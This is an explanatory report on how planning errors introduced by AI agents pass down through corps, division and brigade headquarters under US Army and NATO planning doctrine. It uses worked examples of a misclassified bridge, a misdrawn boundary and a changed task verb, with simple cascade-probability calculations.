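# How Planning Errors by AI Agents Pass Between Corps, Division and Brigade Headquarters

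## How headquarters at different levels plan the same operation

When an army plans a large operation, several of its headquarters plan it at once. The corps headquarters plans for the whole force, each division under the corps plans its own share, and each brigade plans a part of its division's share. Soldiers call these levels "echelons". Time is nearly always short, so the lower headquarters usually start planning from early, incomplete orders before the higher ones have finished.

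Armed forces have begun to hand parts of this staff work to AI agents, which are language models that carry out several steps of a task with tools and pass their output to people or other agents. Like staff officers, agents make mistakes. Suppose an agent at corps overstates a bridge's load limit, and the corps plan sends tanks across it. Divisions and brigades may then build their plans around a bridge that can't hold them, even though their own staffs made no error. How easily such errors spread depends a good deal on planning routines much older than AI, especially on who sends what to whom and when. The US Army publishes its routines in detail, and NATO's are similar enough for a useful comparison.

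### Corps, divisions, brigades and their staffs

A US Army brigade usually has a few thousand soldiers in several battalions, under a colonel. A division, under a major general, typically has 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers and controls two to five combat brigades along with artillery, aviation and supply units. A corps, under a lieutenant general, controls two to five divisions and some supporting brigades of its own. These numbers vary because commanders regroup units for each operation.

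Each of these headquarters has a commander and a staff divided into sections for intelligence, operations, artillery and air support, supply, communications and other fields. Each section keeps a "running estimate", a constantly updated record of the facts and assumptions in its field. A chief of staff, or an executive officer at brigade, sets the timetable and makes the sections keep to it.

According to the U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0 The Operations Process* (2019), the higher the headquarters, the more time and staff it generally has to explore options, and headquarters from division upward often plan for several time horizons at once. But the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, an article on division planning in large-scale combat, reports that division staffs struggle to man their planning cells and to understand what each cell is for. The shortage of planners is one plausible reason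 headquarters would want AI agents.

### The seven steps

Headquarters from battalion upward use a method called the military decision-making process. (Companies and smaller units have no formal staff and use a shorter procedure.) It has seven steps:

1. Receipt of mission: the headquarters learns of a new task, alerts its staff, collects maps and higher orders, and draws up a planning timetable.
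2. Mission analysis: the staff studies the higher order, the enemy, the ground and its own resources, and works out what the unit must do and why.
3. Course-of-action development: the staff sketches one or more broad ways of accomplishing the mission.
4. Course-of-action analysis: the staff plays each option through against the enemy's likely responses, usually in a war game.
5. Course-of-action comparison: the staff weighs the options against criteria that the commander approved earlier.
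6. Course-of-action approval: the commander picks an option, changes one, or rejects them all and sends the staff back to step three.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition: the staff turns the chosen option into an order, issues it, and hands the plan to the officers who will run the operation.

Each planning step normally uses the output of the one before it, though staffs can go back to an earlier step when they learn something new. A handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, the Army's office for collecting experience from training and operations, warns that when the staff of a single headquarters does not know the steps well, errors made early become "increasingly problematic as planning continues".

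Mission analysis connects the plans of successive headquarters. The staff first reads the order from above closely, including the intent of the commander two levels up, and lists the assumptions it has received from there. It also carries out intelligence preparation of the battlefield, a systematic study of enemy, terrain, weather and civilians. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) describes that study as "the fundamental assumption that the rest of a plan is based on". An error in the study is about as serious as a planning error can be, and the study's results are among the first things a headquarters sends to those below it.

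The Army covered the planning process in Field Manual 5-0 in 2005, had moved it to FM 6-0 by 2014, and returned it to a dedicated planning manual in 2022 with *Planning and Orders Production*, part of the current FM 5-0 series. Rich Creed, the Army's doctrine director, explained in the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* that his office had consolidated three manuals into two. The 2020 staff guide, which lists the contents of each order item by item, predates that change and draws on FM 6-0, so some of its details may be out of date.

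### Three warning orders and an operation order

Before step seven, a staff sends its subordinates warning orders, which are early, partial notices of what is coming that let them begin their own planning. There are traditionally three. Soldiers number them by their place in the process, so "warning order 2" may be the third or fourth one that a headquarters sends.

The first warning order goes out at the end of step one, before the staff has begun its analysis. At a minimum, it gives the type of operation, its general location, an initial timeline, the higher headquarters' mission and intent, the general enemy situation, and any movement or reconnaissance that must start immediately. The staff guide's example requires no entry in the mission paragraph because the issuing headquarters has not yet worked out its own mission. Most of the order's content therefore comes from the higher headquarters.

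The headquarters issues warning order 2 after the mission analysis briefing, once the commander has given planning guidance. It adds the approved mission statement, the commander's intent (a few sentences on the purpose of the operation, its key tasks and the conditions that should hold at the end), the main findings on enemy and terrain, an updated timeline, guidance on risk, and the questions the commander most needs answered. For soldiers with reconnaissance or security tasks, it serves as the operation order. They start acting on it soon after it arrives, well before the rest of the unit moves and before their own headquarters has chosen a course of action. An error in it can therefore put people in the wrong place while most of the planning remains to be done.

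After the commander chooses a course of action in step six, the staff issues the third warning order. It contains a complete description of the situation, a concept of operations (how the subordinate units will act together, and in what sequence), the main tasks for each subordinate unit, updated map graphics and a first version of the supply plan. The staff guide advises that "Perfection is the enemy of good enough" at this point, and that staffs should meet the minimum requirements, issue the order and provide the final details later.

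The operation order is the full directive. Its five paragraphs cover the situation, mission, execution, sustainment (supply, transport and medical support), and command and communications. Annexes give the detail on intelligence, fires, engineering and other subjects. Staff officers build the order largely from material they already have. The statement of the chosen course of action becomes the concept of operations, the sketch becomes the map overlay, and the running estimates become the starting point for the annexes. The guide recommends preparing everything from the start in a format that transfers easily into the orders, because making a product twice usually takes too long. This reuse can also carry an early mistake from a working slide into a signed order without anyone retyping it.

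The staff checks the order in two ways before the commander approves it. In a "reconciliation", it reads the whole document for gaps and contradictions between the base order and its annexes. In a "crosswalk", it compares the order with those of higher and neighboring headquarters. Commanders sign the base order and should review the annexes, but they normally do not sign the annexes. After the commander issues the order, subordinate leaders give a confirmation brief, in which they explain the intent, their tasks and the purpose of those tasks back to the commander. These checks are good at finding disagreements between documents, or between a document and someone's understanding of it, but a wrong bridge limit that appears in the same form everywhere would pass all of them.

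### Planning in sequence, in parallel and together

NATO's main planning publication, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), describes three ways of spreading planning across echelons and lists the advantages and disadvantages of each.

In sequential planning, the higher commander and staff finish planning before the subordinate headquarters begin. This tends to produce detailed, methodical plans. It also minimizes the risk that a subordinate headquarters is working from an outdated plan or picture of the situation. The method takes more time, so NATO considers it better suited to plans made in advance for a situation that may never arise.

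In parallel planning, as the US Army defines it in ADP 5-0, two or more echelons plan the same operation almost simultaneously, with the higher one releasing warning orders along the way. NATO's definition is similar, with the levels starting only briefly apart and depending on a continuous flow of information. The US Army recommends parallel planning when time is short and the plan is likely to be carried out, and its staff guide treats it as the norm. NATO's list of disadvantages includes "risks in terms of reliability of the plan", a greater need for coordination, and dependence on assured communications. NATO's publication does not explain the reliability risk, but it probably arises because lower headquarters are building on work that the higher one may still change.

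In collaborative planning, two or more echelons develop their plans together in real time, sharing information, perceptions and ideas. The lower headquarters help develop the higher one's courses of action, so information passes both ways. NATO says this method makes plans more coherent and brings in ideas that the senior commander and staff had not considered, and suggests it for urgent revisions during an operation. It also warns of a greater risk of groupthink, too much information, micromanagement, and confusion at lower headquarters when events force changes to the plan.

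A headquarters can mix these methods. A corps might plan together with its divisions during mission analysis and then go back to sending them warning orders. The US Army presents both parallel and collaborative planning as ways to save time. It mentions sequential planning only by contrast, as waiting for the higher echelon to finish its plan.

Whatever the planning method, the plans have to nest. In ADP 5-0, nesting means that each echelon's concept of operations serves the purpose of the concept above it. If the corps wants a river crossing so that a fresh division can pass through, then the division that seizes the crossing and the brigade that clears the far bank must each have a mission that contributes to that passage. Nesting governs purpose, and the U.S. Army tells commanders to leave subordinates as much of the method as possible by writing "mission orders", which state what to achieve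 and why. A brigade staff therefore does its own planning and has some chance to notice that a bridge is weaker than corps believes. But two plans can nest perfectly while relying on the same wrong estimate of the bridge's strength.

### The one-third rule and a 72-hour example

Lower headquarters need time too. The Army's rule of thumb is that a headquarters uses one third of the time available before the operation for its own planning and leaves two thirds to its subordinates for planning and preparation. The staff guide makes two thirds the minimum. A headquarters' own share starts when it receives an order and ends when it issues one.

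In the first hypothetical case, a corps receives a mission 72 hours before the operation must begin, and every headquarters waits for the finished order from above.

| Headquarters | Starts planning | Planning time | Issues its order | Time left for units below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corps | hour 0 | 24 hours | hour 24 | 48 hours |
| Division | hour 24 | 16 hours | hour 40 | 32 hours |
| Brigade | hour 40 | about 11 hours | about hour 51 | about 21 hours |

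Each level takes a third of the time the level above left, so after *n* levels (2/3)<sup>*n*</sup> of the original time remains. After corps, division and brigade have planned, that is 8/27, or about 30 percent. The brigade staff sits idle for 40 hours and then has 11 hours to do all seven steps. The battalions, companies and soldiers who have to load vehicles and rehearse get 21 of the 72 hours.

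Parallel planning lets subordinate headquarters start earlier. The staff guide roughly divides a headquarters' planning time into 30 to 35 percent for receipt of mission and mission analysis, 15 to 20 percent for developing courses of action, 30 to 35 percent for analyzing, comparing and approving them, and the rest for writing the order. If the corps divides its 24 hours this way, it issues its second warning order at about hour 7 or 8 and its third at about hour 20. It could issue the first within an hour or so of receiving the mission. If the division then issues its own first warning order just as quickly, the brigade staff can start at around hour 2 or 3, some 37 hours earlier than in the table.

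The division's order is not due until hour 40, and until then all of the brigade's work rests on partial products. At hour 15, for example, a brigade may be working from the division's second warning order, which is based on the corps' second warning order, and the corps will not choose its course of action for another five hours. A mistake in the corps' mission analysis can therefore reach a brigade more than a day before the brigade sees a finished division order. Warning orders can also arrive late or change, as observers at exercises have seen.

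The rule is a guide, and staffs adjust it. One technique in the staff guide is to set aside a quarter of the time for contingencies before dividing the rest. If only the corps does this, 54 of the 72 hours remain, of which the corps takes 18, the division 12 and the brigade 8. The 18 hours in reserve would be useful for making a correction, if someone finds the error in time to issue one.

### What AI agents do in staff planning in late 2026

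The clearest account of agents doing planning work concerns Thunderforge, a program of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying an October report by the trade outlet Breaking Defense, says the technology is deployed across the US commands for the Pacific and Europe and speeds up mission planning, simulation and decision-making. Agents reportedly take hours to build a simulation scenario that traditionally takes specialists weeks to code. Both commands are regional and sit at least one level above any corps. Their planners mostly write campaign plans over weeks or months, much longer than in the 72-hour case.

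The same item gives the only performance figure in circulation: planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output as good as that of control groups or better. Using control groups is the right kind of test, but the item identifies the tester only as a leading defense research organization and gives neither the number of teams nor the method for judging quality. It also promotes an e-book by Scale AI, the company that leads the work on Thunderforge. The test reportedly measured only mission analysis, one of seven planning steps, but Scale AI applies the figure more broadly in its own advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, where it promises to "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%".

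Under the staff guide's allocation of planning time, a 36 percent saving on the first two steps together would shorten a headquarters' total planning time by only 11 to 13 percent. A corps with 24 hours to plan would save a little under three hours. Because the saving comes at the start, the corps could send its second warning order at about hour 5 instead of hour 7 or 8. It is unknown whether the result from a regional command would hold for an army corps. If it does, divisions would receive the agent-assisted mission analysis sooner, along with any errors in it.

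GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose platform for commercial language models, is far more widespread, but its use is much harder to interpret. It has been open to military and civilian staff since December 2025. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), a commentary for the national security site War on the Rocks, puts its users at 1.5 million. They very probably include planners at corps, division and brigade, and some of them will have pasted an order from a higher headquarters into a chatbot and asked for a list of tasks. The user count doesn't show how many planners do this or what happens to the answers.

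Two command-and-control systems are closer to the echelons this report covers. The Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir, combines sensor data and reports on a shared map and helps staffs find targets and pass them on. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did much of the early work with it in a series of exercises that began in 2020, and NATO bought a version in 2025. At corps level, Maven is used mostly for targeting. Next Generation Command and Control is the Army's attempt to replace many separate headquarters systems with one common layer of data and software. It started as a division-level trial in 2025, when the Army began prototyping it with the 4th Infantry Division, and the 25th was added later. Both systems let several headquarters work from the same data. This is different from having an agent write an order, but it affects how widely one wrong entry can spread.

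Other tools are less proven. In June, Tucker (2026) reported on an agentic AI tool intended to give US commanders new target options "within seconds", and noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. A target option is also a much smaller product than a division plan.

None of these accounts describes an agent at one headquarters passing a warning order or other planning product to an agent at the headquarters below. That would be an obvious next step, since the orders have a fixed format and the lower staff starts by reading them. Judging by the public record, an agent's error would still reach the lower headquarters in an order that staff officers have checked for consistency and a commander has signed, or in an annex, which commanders normally leave unsigned.

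## What a subordinate plan takes over from the plan above

Much of a corps order is instruction, such as the mission, tasks, boundaries and timeline. The division must follow these until the corps changes them, even if they contain a mistake. Other parts are information, mainly about the enemy and the ground, which the division may check and correct for its own use. Planning assumptions, which a staff takes as true without proof so that planning can continue, fall somewhere between the two, and the rules for handling them leave the most room for problems.

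In an invented example, a corps is attacking east across a river with three divisions. In the north, the 1st Division has to seize a highway bridge and clear the far bank so that the 3rd Division can cross and continue the attack. An enemy armored force on the near bank, to the south, could drive north and cut the road to the bridge, so the 2nd Division has to block that force until the 3rd Division is across.

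### Mission, tasks and intent

During mission analysis, the division staff works through the corps order to identify the division's tasks. Specified tasks are those the order states, such as seizing the bridge. Implied tasks are whatever else the division must do to accomplish them, such as clearing mines from the approach road. The staff then picks out the essential tasks, on which success depends, and writes the division's mission statement around them. An error in the verb of a specified task can spread widely, because the staff works out implied tasks that fit the wrong verb, assigns troops to them, and hands many of them to the brigades as specified tasks.

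Staffs treat the commander's intent more freely. NATO expects each commander to translate the higher commander's intent and fit it to their own level. A division can do little with a phrase like "ensure the passage of the corps" until someone turns it into particular roads and hours. But a staff officer or an agent can change the meaning in each translation. Brigades have some protection because they read the intent of the commander two levels up. They can compare the division's version with the corps commander's words if the order they receive still contains those words.

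A staff that finds a task odd has standard ways to ask about it. In NATO planning, the commander's initial planning guidance includes issues to clarify with the superior command, and mission analysis includes sending requests for information. But someone has to notice that the task is odd first, and a wrong task often makes sense on its own.

### Boundaries, timeline and forces

A boundary is a line on the map that separates one unit's area from the next. It is one kind of control measure. Others include objectives, the lines that units use to coordinate their progress, and the lines that govern where artillery may fire. The division staff copies the corps' control measures onto its own map and then divides the area inside its boundaries among its brigades. Exact copying leaves little room for misreading, but the division can't correct a misplaced boundary on its own, because it shares that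 line with a neighbor. The corps' mistake will therefore appear on the division's map and on the map of every brigade whose area touches the line.

The staff works backward from the hour of the attack in the corps timeline to set when units must move, refuel and rehearse. An agent that confused local time with Coordinated Universal Time, which armed forces call Zulu time, could shift the attack by several hours. The division would then build a consistent schedule around the wrong time. NATO tells planners to estimate the time available for planning from the worst case, which gives some slack if the corps timeline is too optimistic but does not help a division that arrives three hours early and waits in the open.

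The staff also lists the units that the corps has given it, compares them with the tasks, and asks for more if they fall short. If an agent lists the corps' only heavy bridging company under both the 1st and the 3rd Division, each division will find that it has enough bridging, and each brigade plan that relies on the company will look feasible. The company commander is best placed to notice the error, because he or she receives both sets of orders.

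### The enemy picture, and how a wrong fact becomes a plan

A division takes the corps' study of the enemy and the ground and adds detail for its own area. Since it has its own drones, patrols and analysts, it may well discover that the corps is wrong. But the added detail can also hide an error. If the corps order puts the enemy armored force 60 kilometers away when it is really 30, the division's analysts may calculate its likely routes, speed and refueling stops from the wrong starting point. The brigades then receive a much more detailed picture than the corps had, and the detail can make it look better supported than it is.

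A table in NATO's planning publication shows how a staff gets from a fact to an action. The first column holds a "factor", a significant statement that planners know to be true. The next two columns hold a deduction about what the factor means for the operation and a conclusion about what to do. In NATO's example, the available seaports can handle only limited traffic. The staff deduces that they are inadequate for bringing in large heavy forces quickly, and concludes that the force should send enabling troops ahead to expand the ports and have alternatives ready.

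The same reasoning can also start from a false factor. If the corps wrongly believes that the highway bridge can carry tanks, it can conclude that the 3rd Division can cross without military bridging, and that the corps bridging company can therefore work somewhere else. Both steps are sound, but the bridging company usually receives only the conclusion, as a task at another site. A brigade that reads about the new task has no particular reason to connect it with the load limit of the highway bridge. To check the conclusion, the brigade would have to work back to a factor that may no longer appear in the order.

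NATO's definition of a factor limits the column to things that planners know to be true, so later readers will take any assumption entered there for knowledge.

### How far a staff must accept assumptions from above

Under Joint Publication 5-0, the planning manual for all the US armed forces, subordinate commanders treat assumptions that come from above as true "in the absence of proof to the contrary", but "should challenge those assumptions if they appear unrealistic". Marshall (2011) quoted this rule in *The Joker Is Wild* from the edition then in force, and the manual has been revised several times since.

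Some Army training has put the rule more bluntly, teaching planners to treat a higher commander's assumptions as facts. A staff that provisionally treats an assumption as true still has to find out whether it is, and to object if it looks wrong, but a staff that records it as a fact has no reason to check it. The difference may not show in everyday planning, because a division builds on the assumption either way.

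One good reason to make divisions accept the corps' assumptions is that their plans would stop fitting together if each division substituted its own. The 1st Division might plan on an intact bridge while the 3rd Division, expecting the enemy to blow it up, brought pontoons and planned to arrive ten hours later. The corps may also have reasons for its assumptions that it can't share. NATO's wording is looser than the American rule. Under it, planners at the operational level, which is above most corps, should take into account the assumptions that come with strategic guidance. This leaves planners more room for judgment but also makes it easier for their plans to diverge.

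The duty to challenge is of limited help because it applies only to assumptions that appear unrealistic. A brigade could well challenge an order that assumed a division would cover 200 kilometers of mountain road in a night. It would probably not challenge a false claim that a highway bridge can carry tanks, since many highway bridges can. A brigade that has neither proof nor suspicion of an error is supposed to carry on planning. This is a problem for staffs that use language models, because the models' mistakes tend to be plausible.

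NATO requires an assumption to be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. Planners must not assume away a critical problem, for example by discounting an enemy capability or crediting their own side with one it lacks. They should check each assumption as a possible source of risk, and they need a branch plan, an alternative to use if the assumption turns out to be false. NATO also recommends sending a small liaison and reconnaissance team to the area early, with the planners' prioritized list of key assumptions to confirm. All of these safeguards start from a list of assumptions, so they don't cover an assumption that someone has recorded as a fact.

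The edition of Joint Publication 5-0 that Marshall used told staffs to try to resolve all assumptions before issuing the operation order. Marshall worried that readers would infer they could stop managing assumptions once the order was out. The instruction could also mislead a subordinate headquarters, whose planners have some reason to believe that the corps has confirmed whatever the finished order states as fact, whether or not it did. If they are planning in parallel, they also started from warning orders, before the corps had resolved many of its assumptions.

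### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Many of the assumptions in a plan are never stated as assumptions. Marshall's main example is an operation to evacuate civilians from a foreign country. The commander's intent is that all US citizens and certain other foreigners get out safely and that the embassy is secure. The key tasks include securing the embassy, collecting people at designated points and running a safe haven. All of this assumes that evacuees can reach the collection points, the safe haven will be available, and there will be enough ships or aircraft. If people can't reach the collection points, does the intent require the troops to fetch them? If the plan relies on hired aircraft, will the owners still fly once shooting starts?

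Marshall recommends that staffs search the intent, the tasks and the commander's expected decisions for assumptions of this kind and write them down. This would be harder for a subordinate headquarters than for the one that wrote the order. The subordinate staff sees the task of evacuating people from a collection point, but it didn't hear the discussion in which somebody decided that the roads would probably stay open.

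Marshall proposes a matrix for tracking the assumptions a staff has identified. The staff rates how likely each assumption is to be true, how badly the plan would suffer if it were false, how much risk it brings to the operation, and how sensitive the outcome is to small changes. The staff also records how soon it needs an answer and how much of the necessary information it already has. The matrix links each assumption to the decision that depends on it and to the information that would settle it. Marshall proposed it because doctrine required assumptions to be valid but gave no method for deciding whether they were.

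The load limit of the highway bridge would do badly on most of these ratings. The corps plan fails if the bridge can't carry tanks, and a small shortfall is about as bad as a large one because either would stop them from crossing. A corps could send its matrix down with its warning orders to show divisions and brigades which statements still needed checking, but this would help with the bridge only if the corps had included it in the matrix.

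### How an agent can drop the word "assumed"

Suppose the corps engineers have never inspected the highway bridge and have only found it in old civilian road records. NATO armies give vehicles and bridges class numbers, and a vehicle can normally cross a bridge whose number is at least as high as its own. The engineers noted their guess, Class 100, which would be enough for tanks. The bridge is really Class 40, which is enough for many trucks and lighter armored vehicles but not for a modern Western tank.

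An agent then turns the engineers' notes into a list of crossing sites for the corps order. The wording might change like this:

| Document | What it contains about the bridge |
|---|---|
| Corps engineers' running estimate | "Assumed Class 100 from road records. Not inspected." |
| Crossing-site list in the corps order, written by the agent | "Class 100" |
| 1st Division's mission analysis | "Fact: the highway bridge carries tanks" |
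| Lead brigade's order | "Tank battalion crosses at the highway bridge" |

The agent has left out six words, as a summary often requires, without changing any number or inventing anything. The list may have a column for the class of each bridge but none for how that class was determined. In longer orders the problem can arise without any rewriting, because a paragraph headed "Assumptions" may be pages away from the tasks that depend on it. An agent that extracts only the passages relevant to one brigade may include a task but omit that paragraph.

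The bottom row of the table no longer includes the load limit. It lists just a task that makes sense only if the bridge is strong enough, so the written assumption has become one of Marshall's unwritten ones. A later reader would have to realize the assumption was there before they could check it.

People drop such words too, especially when they are tired and copying from a slide. But a staff officer who wrote the list might still remember, when a brigade calls to ask, that nobody has seen the bridge. An agent that has finished its task may have no memory of this, and the officer who approved the list may never have seen the engineers' note. How often agents drop such words when they work with real orders is unknown. Requiring a source and a status ("confirmed", "assumed", "unknown") for each entry would make the loss less likely, although an agent could still fill in the wrong status.

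### Inherited, misread or made locally

An error in a division's plan can come from the corps order, from the way the division read that order, or from the division's own work. Finding the source requires comparing the corps order as issued, the division's restatement of it, and the division's finished plan.

If the corps order wrongly gives the bridge as Class 100, the division inherits the error. If the corps order gives Class 40 and the division's summary gives Class 100, the division introduced the error when it read or paraphrased the order. If both documents give Class 40 but a division planner sends a tank battalion over the bridge anyway, the division has made its own mistake.

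An inherited error doesn't have to look like the original. The 1st Division might leave its bridging equipment in the rear because it trusts the corps' incorrect figure. That error came from corps, since the division would have decided otherwise with the right figure. But nothing in the corps order resembles the division's decision, so a reviewer could easily blame bad judgment at division.

The label for an error also depends on which headquarters is being described. When the corps agent drops "assumed" from the engineers' note, the corps has made a reading error, and every lower headquarters that uses the result has inherited an error. If the corps order had kept the word and an agent at division had dropped it, the corps order would be sound and the division would have made the reading error.

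The right correction depends on which of these origins an error has. Only the corps can properly correct an inherited error, because a division that quietly fixes its own copy leaves the other divisions with the wrong one. A division can correct a reading error by going back to the corps' text, and a local error by redoing its own work. The origin isn't always obvious. Two brigades with the same mistake may both have inherited it or may both have misread the same ambiguous sentence, and the only way to tell is to check the order.

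### Three errors from one corps agent

Suppose the corps agent makes three errors in the river operation. Besides listing the bridge as Class 100, it gives two divisions inconsistent boundaries and changes "block" to "delay". The corps staff checks the order for consistency, the commander signs it, and the divisions start working from it.

The corps makes the highway bridge the 3rd Division's main route and sends its bridging company elsewhere. The 1st Division tells its lead brigade to capture the bridge intact and send a tank battalion across to clear the far bank. The brigade writes a timetable for the tanks. The plans all agree with one another, so proofreading them again would not reveal an error they share.

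The brigade could notice the error if it has reconnaissance engineers who can measure the bridge's spans and supports, look for damage, and calculate its class. Not every brigade has such engineers, and those that do have other work for them. If the order had described the load limit as assumed, inspecting the bridge would have been an obvious early task. Because the list gives it as "Class 100", someone has to decide to check what looks like a settled fact. The enemy also holds the bridge, so the engineers may have to make a rough estimate from drone photographs until the attack reaches it. By the time they can measure it properly, the tanks may be waiting behind them.

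The corps planners intended a road to be the boundary between the 1st Division in the north and the 2nd Division in the south. The agent prepares a separate extract of the order and map layer for each division. The 2nd Division's extract correctly puts its northern boundary on the road. The 1st Division's puts its southern boundary on a railway three kilometers farther north, so neither division is assigned the strip between the road and the railway.

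Each division then splits its area among its brigades. The 1st Division's southern brigade places its observation posts down to the railway, and the 2nd Division's northern brigade covers the ground up to the road. Both brigade plans match their division orders, and both division orders match the extracts from the corps. Even a careful reader with only one division's papers would find nothing wrong.

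Only someone who compares both divisions' plans could see the gap, such as a corps officer who puts the two map layers on one screen or a liaison officer who carries one division's overlay to the other. The crosswalk with neighboring headquarters should reveal it if the staffs compare the actual lines rather than just confirm that each has a boundary with the other. The two brigades might also find it when they try to agree on a meeting point along their boundary and discover that they don't share one.

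In US Army usage, to block an enemy is to deny it access to an area or stop its advance in a certain direction. To delay an enemy is to trade ground for time by slowing it while avoiding a decisive fight. The corps commander wants the enemy armored force kept south of a canal until the 3rd Division has crossed the river, but the agent writes the 2nd Division's task as "delay the enemy armored force in order to protect the crossing".

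The 2nd Division lists "delay" as a specified task. It chooses a series of positions from the canal back to the road, and orders its leading brigade to hold the canal for six hours and then withdraw. The brigade prepares routes to the rear, places its supplies well back, and lays obstacles to slow the enemy. This would all be competent staff work if the task were a delay. The plans also nest, because the purpose at each level is still to protect the crossing.

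To notice this error, someone has to return to the original intent. A brigade planner who reads the corps commander's statement that no enemy armor may pass the canal should wonder why the brigade has orders to leave it after six hours. If an agent has also paraphrased the intent, perhaps as "limit enemy interference with the crossing", the brigade's copy of the intent will no longer contradict its orders. The corps commander can also notice the error at the confirmation brief, when the 2nd Division's commander explains how the division will delay the enemy. Even an error that somebody has noticed may stay in the plan.

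The errors could also make each other worse. The 2nd Division would fall back to the road and expect the 1st Division to take over the fight there, while the 1st Division's southern brigade waited three kilometers away, behind the railway.

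## How many plans one error reaches

If a corps agent gives the wrong hour for the attack, all three divisions and their brigades may plan around it, but if it writes "delay" instead of "block" in the 2nd Division's task, the error can pass only to that division and its brigades. Simple arithmetic can illustrate how far such errors might spread and how often they would affect many plans at once. The inputs are round numbers because nobody has measured how often real headquarters adopt each other's errors.

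### One corps, three divisions and nine brigades

Suppose a corps has three divisions and each division has three brigades. That makes 13 headquarters, each with its own plan. Twelve links connect them, three from the corps to its divisions and nine from the divisions to their brigades. The inheritance rate, *q*, is the probability that an error in one plan passes to a given plan directly below it.

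An error that starts at corps is certain to be in the corps plan. Each division inherits it with probability *q*, so it reaches 3*q* division plans on average. A brigade gets the error only if its division inherits it and the brigade then inherits it from the division, which has probability *q*². The nine brigades therefore add 9*q*², and the average number of affected plans is

1 + 3*q* + 9*q*².

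This comes to 10.99 of the 13 plans at *q* = 0.9 and 4.75 at *q* = 0.5. The number falls quickly as *q* decreases because most of the plans are two links from corps.

Network researchers call this kind of process an independent cascade. As *A Thorough Comparison Between Independent Cascade and Susceptible-Infected-Recovered Models* (2024) describes it, each newly affected member of a network gets one chance to affect each member it links to, and every attempt is independent of the others. A plan ends up with the error if the error passes along every link on at least one path from the source to that plan.

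| Inheritance rate *q* | Average plans affected by a corps error | Chance that all nine brigades have it | Chance that no brigade has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.75 | 0.02% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 7.51 | 1.4% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 10.99 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 13 | 100% | 0% |

The U.S. Army's *Corps and Division Operations* lists three brigades to a division, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a division usually has four combat brigades and four supporting ones. A corps with three divisions of eight brigades each has 28 plans. At *q* = 0.9, a corps error reaches about 23 of them, almost the same share as in the smaller example.

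The formula also assumes that the error concerns every headquarters. The wrong hour for the attack concerns them all, but the "delay" error can reach only the corps plan, the 2nd Division's plan and the plans of that division's three brigades. At *q* = 0.9, it affects 1 + *q* + 3*q*² = 4.33 plans on average.

### Similar averages, very different joint failures

Divisions and brigades also make their own errors. If each of the 13 headquarters independently starts an error with probability 0.05, the chance of at least one error is 49 percent. When orders flow only downward, a division's error affects 1 + 3*q* plans on average, or 3.7 at *q* = 0.9, and a brigade's error affects only its own plan.

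| Where the error starts | Headquarters | Chance of an error at each | Average plans per error | Expected affected plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corps | 1 | 0.05 | 10.99 | 0.55 |
| Division | 3 | 0.05 | 3.7 | 0.56 |
| Brigade | 9 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.45 |

A plan that contains two errors counts twice. The three results are close because the corps makes few errors but they spread widely, while the brigades together make many that don't spread. The balance depends on *q*. At *q* = 0.5, the corps contributes only 0.24 affected plans and the brigades still contribute 0.45.

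Errors that start at corps tend to reach many brigades together. These averages don't show that, and on their own they could justify dividing a corps's checking effort about equally among the three levels. Once the corps has made an error, the probability that all 12 links pass it on, so that all nine brigade plans contain it, is 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or about 28 percent. The probability that nine brigades each start an error of their own is 0.05<sup>9</sup>, or about 2 in a trillion.

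The 28 percent figure applies only if the corps has made an error. The corps has a 5 percent chance of making one, so the chance that it does and all nine brigades go wrong as a result is 1.4 percent. That is still about seven billion times the chance of nine separate brigade errors. All nine brigades could also go wrong if each division made its own error and passed it to all its brigades, but the chance of that is about 1 in 20,000.

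Corps errors also tend to reach the brigades under one division together. Each brigade has an 81 percent chance of receiving a corps error. If the nine brigades received it independently, all nine would have it about 15 percent of the time. The actual figure is nearly twice that because the three brigades under each division depend on the same link to corps, and none of them receives the error if that link doesn't pass it on.

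A corps can cope with one bad brigade plan by committing its reserve or giving the task to another brigade. This works much less well if the reserve and the other brigade have planned around the same wrong bridge limit. Reliability engineers use the term "common cause failures" for several failures that come from one shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, point out that such failures can undo the benefit of having spares.

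Finding one such failure is also a reason to suspect others. When a nuclear plant component has a defect that its backups could share, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a method for adjusting the estimated chance that they all fail together. Similarly, when a brigade finds an error in its own plan, the numbers above give a 63 percent chance that the error came from division or corps. The chance that any particular other brigade has the same error is 57 percent if it is in the same division and 24 percent if it is in a different one.

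### A model with repeated exposure and recovery

The calculation so far assumes that each headquarters has one chance to inherit an error and that nobody fixes it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models groups of AI agents without either assumption. The model follows a single false claim through rounds of messages. An agent has "adopted" the claim if its output states the claim or relies on it. A division plan that sends tanks over the highway bridge would count, even if it never mentioned the load limit.

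The model has two main parameters. Transmission, β, is the probability that one agent's output leads a reader to adopt the claim in a given round. Recovery, δ, is the probability that an agent drops the claim in a round, whether because it forgets, corrects itself or checks an outside source. If *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim in round *t*, then

*s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) + (1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏<sub>*j*</sub> (1 − β *s<sub>j</sub>*(*t*))].

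The first part covers agents that had the claim and kept it. The second covers agents that didn't have it but picked it up from at least one of the agents *j* whose output they read. The product is the chance that none of those agents passed it on. With β = 0.3, a division that reads one wrong plan has a 30 percent chance of adopting the error. If it reads three plans with the same error, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent.

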